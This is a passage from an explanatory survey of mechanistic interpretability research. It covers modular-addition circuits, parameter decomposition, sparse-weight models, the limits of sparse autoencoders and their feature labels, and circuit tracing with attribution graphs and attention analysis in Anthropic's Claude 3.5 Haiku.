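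In a Pizza network, the midpoint of the two numbers lies at half the angle of their sum, so the MLP has to double the angle. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons handle one main frequency and that each has its own offset, an angle φ that shifts the wave it responds to. The offset in the neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice the offset in its input weights. Adding up many such neurons, with offsets spread fairly evenly around the circle, approximates this integral:

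∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] · cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The integral runs over a full circle, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is two thirds of the Clock's score. Each neuron works like one of the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve, and together the rectangles add up to roughly the value of the integral.

The approximation was off by 3% to 5% when checked against all inputs. Yip and colleagues also used it to prove a limit on the error without running every input, as in the work on compact proofs. The limits they could prove were between 48% and 70%, more than ten times the real error. They attribute the difference to not fully understanding why the network's unevenly placed rectangles work so well.

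They also found that, in the network they studied, the Clock formula fitted the complete scores better than the Pizza formula did, explaining 98% of the variation compared with 86%. This is because most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. The second frequency helps most when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza method is weak. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles at these doubled frequencies but thought they played no significant role in the predictions. Their comparison of the two formulas used isolated circles, so it left the extra ones out.

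The explanation fits some networks better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. In another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons failed to match. They analyzed networks with fixed attention, so their results don't directly explain the MLP in the network Nanda and colleagues studied.

These explanations describe finished networks but don't explain why training produces them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an answer for two-layer networks without attention. It describes a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some parts of a network happen to start with favourable random weights and come to dominate during training.

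After several years of work, researchers can describe how some networks add two numbers, including what most of the neurons do. These networks have one or two layers and do a single task with a few thousand possible inputs. The mathematics of the task was known in advance.

### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into components. These must add up to the original weights, so no part of the weights is left out.

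Neuron A in the four-input network has the weights 2, 2, −1 and −1. One way to split them is (2, 2, 0, 0) plus (0, 0, −1, −1). On the input 1100, the second component contributes nothing, so we can remove it. On 1111, the network needs both components, because without the second one neuron A would be positive and the network would wrongly answer yes. We can also split the same weights into (1, 1, 1, 1) plus (1, 1, −2, −2), but then the network needs both components even on 1100.

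A network's parameters can be split in infinitely many ways that add up exactly to the original, so an exact sum doesn't make a split informative. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore also requires that the network use as few components as possible on each input and that each component be simple. An earlier version of the method needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical. The 2025 version worked on models only slightly larger and more complex than the earlier version could handle, and the paper still relied on toy models to check that the method found the right mechanisms.

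In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a real but small language model, with four layers and 67 million weights. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 were in use. Each component responds to one pattern in the activations and adds another pattern to the output. On average, the model needs only 205 components at each token.

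They trained a second network to predict which components they could remove for a given token without changing the output. They then tested its predictions by removing the supposedly unneeded components in different combinations, including some that a search had picked to do as much damage as possible.

The components don't quite add up to the original weights, so a correction term for each matrix makes up the difference. Without the correction terms, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.72, a level the original model reached after 82% of its training computation. If the model keeps only the components marked as needed at each token, the loss is 2.94, which the original reached after 12%. The decomposition held up fairly well against a short search for damaging combinations of components but failed against a long one. Some components that look unneeded evidently matter in combination, although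 Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to survive every attack.

Even an exact split would leave thousands of components to interpret. Some have a clear role, such as one that responds to certain linking verbs, like "is", and works with another to detect "it" followed by such a verb. Others seem to do two unrelated jobs. The decomposition also leaves out more than half of the model's weights, which are in the table that converts tokens into numbers and back. Bushnaq and colleagues add that treating the components as the network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

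In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, researchers used their understanding of the components to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, which tests that understanding better than giving the components plausible labels. Their post announcing the paper calls parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) has since proposed a version that ties the components more closely to features in the activations, which is meant to make the method easier to scale.

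### Training networks that are easier to explain

Another approach is to change the network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so there is less to trace.

For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. The circuits were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models with a similar loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by adding connections, but this made its description longer. These circuits explain only the chosen tasks, and finding many of them in a model does not necessarily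 explain the whole model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The overall fraction is much larger if zero weights count as explained, but those are easy to explain because they have no effect.

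Sparse training doesn't explain the dense models people already use. To connect the two, the OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. The combined model still predicts text well when some layers come from one model and some from the other. A circuit found in the sparse model may therefore help explain the dense one, but only as far as the translation preserves what the dense model was doing.

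## What do sparse autoencoders fail to capture?

Researchers who want to explain a large model that already exists usually leave its weights alone and train a sparse autoencoder on its activations. For each token, the autoencoder takes the list of activations at one point in the network, the activation vector, and rewrites it as a sum:

activation vector = constant + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ + error vector

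Each *d* is the direction of one feature in the dictionary, and each direction is a fixed vector the same length as the activation vector. Each *f* is the strength of that feature on this token, and nearly all the strengths are zero. The right-hand side without the error vector is the reconstruction, and the error vector is the difference between the activation and the reconstruction.

Sparse autoencoders are trained to keep both the error and the number of active features low. Some versions minimize the squared length of the error plus a penalty for active features, while others keep only the *k* strongest features and set the rest to zero. The two aims conflict. Take an activation vector with only two numbers, (2.6, 4.3), and a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If only one feature may be active, the best choice is the third at strength 5, which gives (3, 4) and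 leaves an error of (−0.4, 0.3). Using the first two features together would remove the error, but their strengths would just be the original numbers, 2.6 and 4.3.

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible direction. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature and reveal nothing about the network.

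### Two measures of what is missing

Unexplained variance is the average squared length of the error vector, divided by the average squared distance of the activation vectors from their mean. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an autoencoder that always returns the mean.

The other common measure is the effect on the model's predictions. Researchers substitute the reconstruction for the original activation vector, run the rest of the network and see how much the loss rises. They often report the result as "loss recovered":

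loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Here "loss with zeros" is the loss when every number in the activation vector is set to zero. This damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. In an early large-scale test, Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Replacing the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions recovered 98.2% of the loss, but it raised the loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computation. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred to state the result as equivalent training computation.

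*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a similar result for Pythia 160M, a far smaller model. Inserting one autoencoder into its residual stream reduced its performance to about that of a version trained on 10% of the data.

When researchers edit a feature to test its effect, they can avoid this damage by adding the original error vector back to the edited reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, warns that if an experiment drops the error, it measures the effects of the edit and the reconstruction damage together. Circuit tracing also keeps the error, as error nodes.

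Unexplained variance is a poor guide to how much the missing part matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder that used 593 features for a direction with high variance but no effect on the model's output after the first token. It also reviews an experiment that split each concept's activation pattern into two parts. The smaller part, chosen for its influence on the model's words, held 6% to 7% of the variance. Replacing it with the same part of another concept's pattern put that other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for replacing the larger part.

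### Errors hidden by one direction

Some published figures for unexplained variance are also misleadingly low. In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first in a text, produce enormous activations that nearly all lie along one direction. An autoencoder can reconstruct that direction almost perfectly and score well even if it does much worse on everything else.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance in the model's activations but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models they compared, with 64 features active at a time, that unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%.

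They then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, so that the autoencoder could use all its features on the rest. This cut the remaining error by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models, so most of the error evidently has some other cause.

Delisle and Tan also checked autoencoders that other groups had released. For Gemma Scope 2, Google's 2025 collection, the unexplained share was typically about twice as large outside the dominant direction as overall. For Qwen Scope it was about 99 times as large, but the two shares were nearly equal once Delisle and Tan excluded the most extreme 0.8% of activations. Qwen Scope's developers had also excluded extreme activations in training, so the larger ratio is not a fair measure of their work. The two shares were also nearly equal for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two older collections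 used in the most detailed study of the error vector.

### Predicting the error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked whether the error has any structure. They examined 329 autoencoders for Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, Gemma 2 with 9 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and ignored roughly the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activation vectors. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

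They first predicted the squared length of the error from a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector. The prediction accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation, depending on the autoencoder, which they summarise as over 90%. Predictions based only on the current token were much worse, except in the first few layers.

They then predicted the error vector itself, using a separate weighted sum for each of its numbers. The predictions accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation, which they summarized as "about half". Shi and colleagues caution that the score is an average over the numbers in the vector, some of which vary much more than others, so it doesn't mean that half of the total error is predictable.

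Larger autoencoders made their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small autoencoder's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger one's error well, though less well as the difference in size grew.

Engels and colleagues called the predictable part of the error vector linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear error remained a roughly constant share of the variance, provided the number of active features stayed the same. For one layer of the larger Gemma model, Shi and colleagues give the fitted formula for total unexplained variance with a dictionary of *n* features:

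unexplained variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × *n*^(−0.317)

By this formula, a dictionary of 16,000 features leaves about 31% unexplained and one of a million leaves about 22%. No dictionary, however large, would leave less than 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation from the sizes researchers have tried, and it applies only to this kind of autoencoder.

Three further experiments compared the two kinds of error:

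- The length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation vector.
- New autoencoders trained on each kind left 59% of the nonlinear error unexplained and 54% of the linear error. The features from the linear error were also about five percentage points easier to interpret, as judged by a language model.
- Adding either kind back to the reconstruction lowered the model's loss roughly in proportion to the amount added, so both affect its predictions.

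Attempts to reduce the error had modest results. An autoencoder normally chooses its active features in one quick calculation. Engels and colleagues replaced this with a slower search for the best combination. The search cut total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Autoencoders on neighbouring components of the network helped more with the nonlinear error. They predicted 4% to 14% of it, and 6% to 10% of the total error.

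### Is the error just noise?

Some of a sparse autoencoder's error can be predicted from the activation vector, so the error is not just random mistakes unrelated to that vector. Engels and colleagues suggest three sources. The dictionary may lack some of the network's features. The activations may contain a dense component, which no small set of features can reproduce. The autoencoder may also get the directions or strengths of features slightly wrong. They think the part of the error that is linearly predictable comes mostly from the first two sources and the rest mostly from the third.

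To test this, they built artificial activation vectors out of known features and added controlled amounts of random noise to the vectors and to the autoencoder's reconstructions. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the vectors, and their estimate of the autoencoder's own errors had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions.

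In this test, the noise in the artificial activation vectors counted as predictable error, because the error was predicted from vectors that included the noise. Predictable error in a real model could also include noise in the network's own activations. Gao and colleagues had already suggested that such noise might explain why their error didn't seem to approach zero as dictionaries grew. Being able to predict the error from the activations therefore doesn't by itself show that the error contains features a person could understand.

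There is evidence that sparse autoencoders miss at least some of what a model represents. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but a dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. The model must represent the missing boroughs somehow, and a bigger dictionary might have found them.

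### Training on medical text alone

O'Neill and colleagues argue that an autoencoder trained on general text uses up its dictionary on common patterns. They trained autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope autoencoders, which were trained on general text. The medical autoencoders consistently explained 15% to 20% more of the variance and recovered more of the loss. Their features included ones for infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste, while the Gemma Scope features listed in the paper include ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

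The remaining error was smaller, and less of it was linearly predictable. This fits the idea that much of the linear error comes from features the dictionary has no room for. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder of reasonable size can learn every feature a domain requires, but their results don't establish this, because nonlinear error remained. The gain also comes from using a narrower range of text. The data came mostly from medical exams in a uniform format, and an autoencoder that works well on exam questions may do badly on a doctor's notes or any other text.

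An autoencoder can also reconstruct every token well and still leave out something about the whole passage. In preliminary work, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with ones trained on the average activation over a whole conversation turn. In one example, a model asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it answered 95. The most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active whole-turn feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the whole-turn features as a description 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn from ten candidates only 74% of the time using those features, compared with 95% using the ordinary ones.

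### From features to labels

A feature is a list of numbers, so people need a label in words to understand it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual labeling procedure. A language model reads a sample of texts that activate the feature and writes a label of about 10 to 20 tokens. The model then uses only the label to predict where the feature will be active in other text.

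Feature labels are often too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well on a test that mainly measures how much of the feature's activity a label predicts, even though it wrongly predicts activity everywhere else the word appears. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled as web development instructions. Text written to fit that label didn't activate the feature, because the feature responds to the programming language Dart.

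Delisle and Tan tested labels for the 100 most important features in each of eight models. Their score is the probability that a language model, given the label, ranks a passage that activates the feature above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. In Pythia-1.4B, the average was 0.55 or 0.67, depending on which language model wrote the labels and which did the scoring. After they removed the dominant direction, the averages rose to 0.73 and 0.74. However, scores fell in two of the eight models.

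A high score on a labelling test can be misleading. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which an autoencoder scored 0.87 with part of it frozen at random starting values and the rest trained, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's label as a hypothesis, and count it as weakly supported if the only evidence is a selection of texts that activate the feature. They want labels tested on similar texts that shouldn't activate it.

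Different features can also have the same label. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, Jordan F. (2026) analysed 722 features that people had labelled and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. On average, a label supplied 70% of the information needed to identify a feature, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely features. Some of this sharing may be harmless, since the "plural nouns" features came from 18 layers and a network could represent the same property in many places. But readers can't tell from the label how those features differ.

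Paulo and Belrose measured how these losses affect a model's predictions. They replaced one MLP block in Pythia 160M with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to produce a block's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. They then replaced the real feature strengths with a language model's estimates, based on each feature's label and the text. Even after they adjusted the estimates to have a realistic spread, the model's loss was about as high as when they set the block's output to zero. The same experiment with a sparse autoencoder gave similar results.

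The main problem was false alarms. Using the labels, the language model correctly identified inactive features only about 80% of the time. At that rate, more than 6,000 features would be wrongly marked active on each token. Even at 99%, there would be over 300, ten times the number that should be active. Gao and colleagues had tried something similar on GPT-2, using automatically generated word patterns instead of English labels. In the best case, the model predicted text better than a simple method that looks only at the previous token, but the patterns missed most of what the autoencoder had captured.

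Natural language autoencoders are meant to avoid the separate labelling step by replacing the dictionary with an English description. One part of the system describes the activation vector in words, and another reconstructs the vector from the description. However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that good reconstruction doesn't require the words to be related in meaning to the activation. The descriptions stay in fluent English because of how training starts and a penalty for drifting away from it, so a readable description that gives a good reconstruction may still be a poor account of what the activation represents.

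## How much of one answer can a circuit trace account for?

A list of labelled features describes what is active at one point in a network, but not how the network gets from a question to an answer. Circuit tracing links features into a chain of steps for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

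In one circuit-tracing example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training data.

In Lindsey and colleagues' diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then activate "say Austin" features, which make the answer "Austin" more likely. Producing this diagram from the model took six steps and lost information.

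### From the model to the diagram

The researchers began by replacing the model's MLP blocks, because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. An ordinary transcoder replaces a single block. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the MLP block at that layer and every later one. Haiku's cross-layer transcoder had 30 million features, with about 235 active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

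This replacement model can also have a different structure from the original. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path through seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer, which is easier to read. But the per-layer graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the same reinforcement happens in the original model, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model gets its answer.

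Small errors in the replacement model build up from layer to layer. For each prompt, researchers therefore measure the difference between the real and reconstructed MLP outputs and add it back as a fixed amount. These corrections, called error nodes, feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, and nobody can interpret them. With the corrections in place, every activation matches the original model's on that prompt. This would happen however bad the transcoder was, so the match is not evidence of a good explanation.

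The researchers also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one. They keep these patterns, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, fixed at their values from the original model's run. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's strength multiplied by a fixed weight. The resulting graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why it moved there.

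Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the connections responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of connections by a factor of 500.

Hundreds of nodes may still be left. The researchers label them and group those with similar roles by hand. One feature in the "Texas" group responds to text about law and government in Texas, but the label leaves out law and government because they don't matter for this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping and found no method that could produce all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed an automated procedure, which counts only the grouped features as explained when scoring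 the simplified graph.

The final diagram shows only the groups of features that the researchers consider most important. Lindsey and colleagues concentrated on the route through Texas, but they also found direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin", so the model seems to use two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time. They also found a feature in a late layer that makes "Austin" less likely when it is the probable next word, and they aren't sure what it is for. These diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that indicate only that an arithmetic prompt is about maths. For that reason, Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams account for.

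### Testing the Texas step

The diagram describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram by changing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features led Haiku to give answers that weren't capitals.

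The researchers then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the model's "California" features. When they added these to the Dallas prompt and suppressed the "Texas" features, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps with places that aren't US states needed stronger changes to the features.

Some of these results were bound to agree with the graph. The researchers hold attention fixed, along with the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect in the graph has to appear up to that layer. The later links in a chain and the final answer could have disagreed with the graph, so "Sacramento" is better evidence than the weakening of the "Texas" features.

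The swap is good evidence that Haiku represents the state and uses it to choose the capital, but it doesn't show how much of the original answer depended on that step. The researchers often have to push features to negative values, not just to zero, to get a clear effect, so the size of the effect doesn't measure the feature's normal contribution.

### The influence matrix

Ameisen and colleagues score a graph by how much of the influence on the output passes through features and how much comes from error nodes. They divide the absolute value of each input to a node by the sum of those values, so that each node's input shares add up to 1. They put the shares in a matrix *A*, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node.

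*A* contains only direct influence. Multiplying it by itself gives *A*², the influence along paths of two steps, *A*³ gives paths of three steps, and so on. Adding them all up gives the influence matrix:

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum ends because influence only runs forwards through the graph, so the number of nodes limits how long a path can be.

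Suppose the output draws 0.7 of its input from a feature and 0.3 from an error node. The feature draws 0.8 of its own input from a token in the prompt and 0.2 from a second error node. The influence of each node on the output is then:

| Node | Direct | Through the feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 |
| Token | – | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.56 |
| First error node | 0.30 | – | 0.30 |
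| Second error node | – | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.14 |

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt rather than from error nodes. Here it is 0.56, and the two error nodes supply the other 0.44.

The completeness score looks at each node's own inputs and asks what share comes from something other than an error node. It then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output and giving the output itself a weight of 1. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out the formula, following Ameisen and colleagues. For the small graph, it gives:

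(1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.7) = 0.74

The completeness score is higher because it gives partial credit. A path that starts at an error node but is free of error for most of its length raises the completeness score and adds nothing to the replacement score.

Neither score measures how well the features alone would reproduce the answer. Suppose a feature adds 7 to the output and an error node adds 3, for a total of 10. If the error node subtracted 3 instead, the total would be 4, but both scores would stay the same because they use absolute sizes. Both scores also take the attention patterns as given, so a graph with perfect scores could still leave out why the model attended to the right word.

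A perfect score is easy to get. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from a model's own MLP neurons and notes that using all of them gives a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph leaves nothing out, because the neurons are the original computation, but it has the same drawback as the list of weights. The scores are only informative alongside the number of nodes and how easy those nodes are to understand.

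### What the measurements cover

Most of the published measurements come from a smaller, 18-layer research model rather than from Haiku. For one prompt that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features produced a graph with a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. The replacement score means that the features left about 39% of the influence on the output unexplained.

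On the same prompt, separate transcoders for each layer gave almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Longer paths may explain part of the lower replacement score, because error can enter at every step. On another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones.

Without error nodes, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the 18-layer model on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the 18-layer model got wrong and prompts on which it was more than 80% confident.

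Pruning lowers a graph's scores, since the removed nodes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 27 nodes is much easier to study than one of 236, but over 40% of the input to the smaller graph's most important nodes comes from sources that the graph doesn't explain.

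To check whether influence in a graph predicts real effects, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how the downstream features changed. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and actual effect was 0.72, so the graphs were fairly good at ordering effects by size. A rank correlation doesn't measure how accurately they predicted the sizes themselves.

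The researchers tested how well the error-corrected replacement predicts the effects of a change by making the same changes in it and in the original 18-layer model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences compounded over the following layers. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they predicted the size of these effects less accurately. The researchers suspect the frozen rescaling factors are responsible, because the original model can adjust these factors after a change and the replacement can't.

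Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs for Haiku gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are mostly successes. On unusual prompts, error nodes can take up so much of the graph that nobody can trace the answer back to the question.

Other groups have since reported similar or higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reaches about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which are both probably much smaller than Haiku. Zhuo and colleagues got 0.617 and 0.902 on Qwen3-8B-Base, with 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

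These figures do not establish a trend, because the models, dictionaries and prompts all differ. Even on the same prompts, a higher score does not always mean better reconstruction. One transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues tested left 32% of the variance unexplained and had a replacement score of 0.589, while another left less than 28% unexplained but scored 0.577. They attribute the first transcoder's higher score to its larger number of active features (452 per token, compared with 360), since more features create more paths that bypass the error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) found that both scores also rise with the length of a conversation, for reasons that remain unclear.

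### Two answers that depend on attention

Ameisen and colleagues describe prompts on which frozen attention made their graphs almost useless. One is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier word "Sally" directly to the answer. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model repeated "Sally" rather than another word in the prompt, such as "visiting" or "sad".

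Earlier research on small transformers had explained how they continue repeated phrases. An attention block has several attention heads, each with its own pattern, and each copies its own kind of information. An "induction head" finds an earlier appearance of the current word and copies the word that came next. In this case, the model has to find the word that followed "Aunt". The graph leaves out this search because it happens when the model forms its attention pattern, which the method takes as given.

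The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answers B. In the graph, the answer comes from the letter "B" and from a feature active on the text after "(B)". The graph doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

With further work by hand, the researchers found three features that seem to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and they showed through interventions that these features were crucial. They guessed that a head at the end of the prompt attends to these features and copies the letter attached to them. But they could not test the whole explanation with their graphs, and they listed other possible ones.

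### Features that matter because they are off

An attribution graph shows only active features, but an answer sometimes depends on a feature being inactive. The four-input network from the first section is an extreme case. It answers no on 1111 because the last two inputs pull neuron A down to zero. Neuron B is also at zero, so a graph of the active neurons would be empty.

Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names turn them off. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku can answer partly because the "can't answer" features are off. The graph leaves out inactive features, so it shows neither these features nor the connection that turned them off. This gap also matters for explaining made-up answers, since a familiar name can turn off the "can't answer" features even when Haiku doesn't know the fact.

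The researchers found this mechanism by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a familiar name such as Michael Jordan and one with an invented name such as Michael Batkin, and concentrating on features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This works when someone already suspects what the relevant contrast is. Otherwise, they would have to search tens of millions of inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest, as future work, looking for features that become active after a single ablation.

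### Filling in the attention patterns

The Anthropic team returned to both attention problems four months later. In Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, the starting point is the score that an attention head gives to each pair of positions. The position that is looking for information is the query, and the position it might attend to is the key. The score depends on the residual stream at both. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is also a sum, with one term for every pair of features:

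score = sum of (query feature's strength × key feature's strength × weight for that pair) + terms involving constants and errors

Listing the largest terms shows which features made the head attend to a position. The researchers also work out how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, one set of heads carries information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". Their attention scores come mostly from "first name" features at the query and, at the key, features for titles that precede a name. A feature at "Sally" then marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, and copy "Sally".

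To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature where the second set of heads reads it. The model stopped answering "Sally" and gave other typical names for aunts. They had to suppress the feature in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, and they suspect that when some heads stop attending to the name, others take over. When they froze the remaining heads, they needed to do so in fewer than half as many.

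The earlier paper's guess about the multiple-choice prompt was largely right. A fairly small group of heads tends to attend to correct answers, more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. The researchers checked this by weakening the "correct answer" features on B and adding them to A or C.

These explanations are also incomplete. A head divides its attention among all the positions, so a high score for one matters only relative to the others. A full account would also explain why the head didn't attend elsewhere, but the researchers still have to look for those reasons by hand. They also left out the effect of word order, which probably matters when a text mentions more than one aunt.

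The number of chains of heads between two distant layers grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so the researchers could not calculate each head's share of a long connection. To keep each connection short, they replaced the cross-layer transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer. But this makes effects through the MLP blocks nonlinear, and what the graph shows about them may apply only to the exact prompt being traced.

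In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) propose another way to explain attention scores. They split the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. The score is high when features at the query and key positions align within one of these parts.

An explanation of what a head does on one prompt may be too narrow to describe the head in general. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined the multiple-choice head on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among its strongest examples. The head seems to find and copy whatever the model has marked as relevant, including in dialogues and in tasks where the model classifies a text as positive or negative. Luger and colleagues think this is a single general behaviour, but they can't yet describe it precisely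 enough to test.

The researchers only partly understood another attention head. In 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country when one of them did not, the head attended most from the country's name to the wrong city 98% of the time. But on ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples didn't clearly fit this pattern, and some had nothing to do with places.

### How much of the network an answer needs

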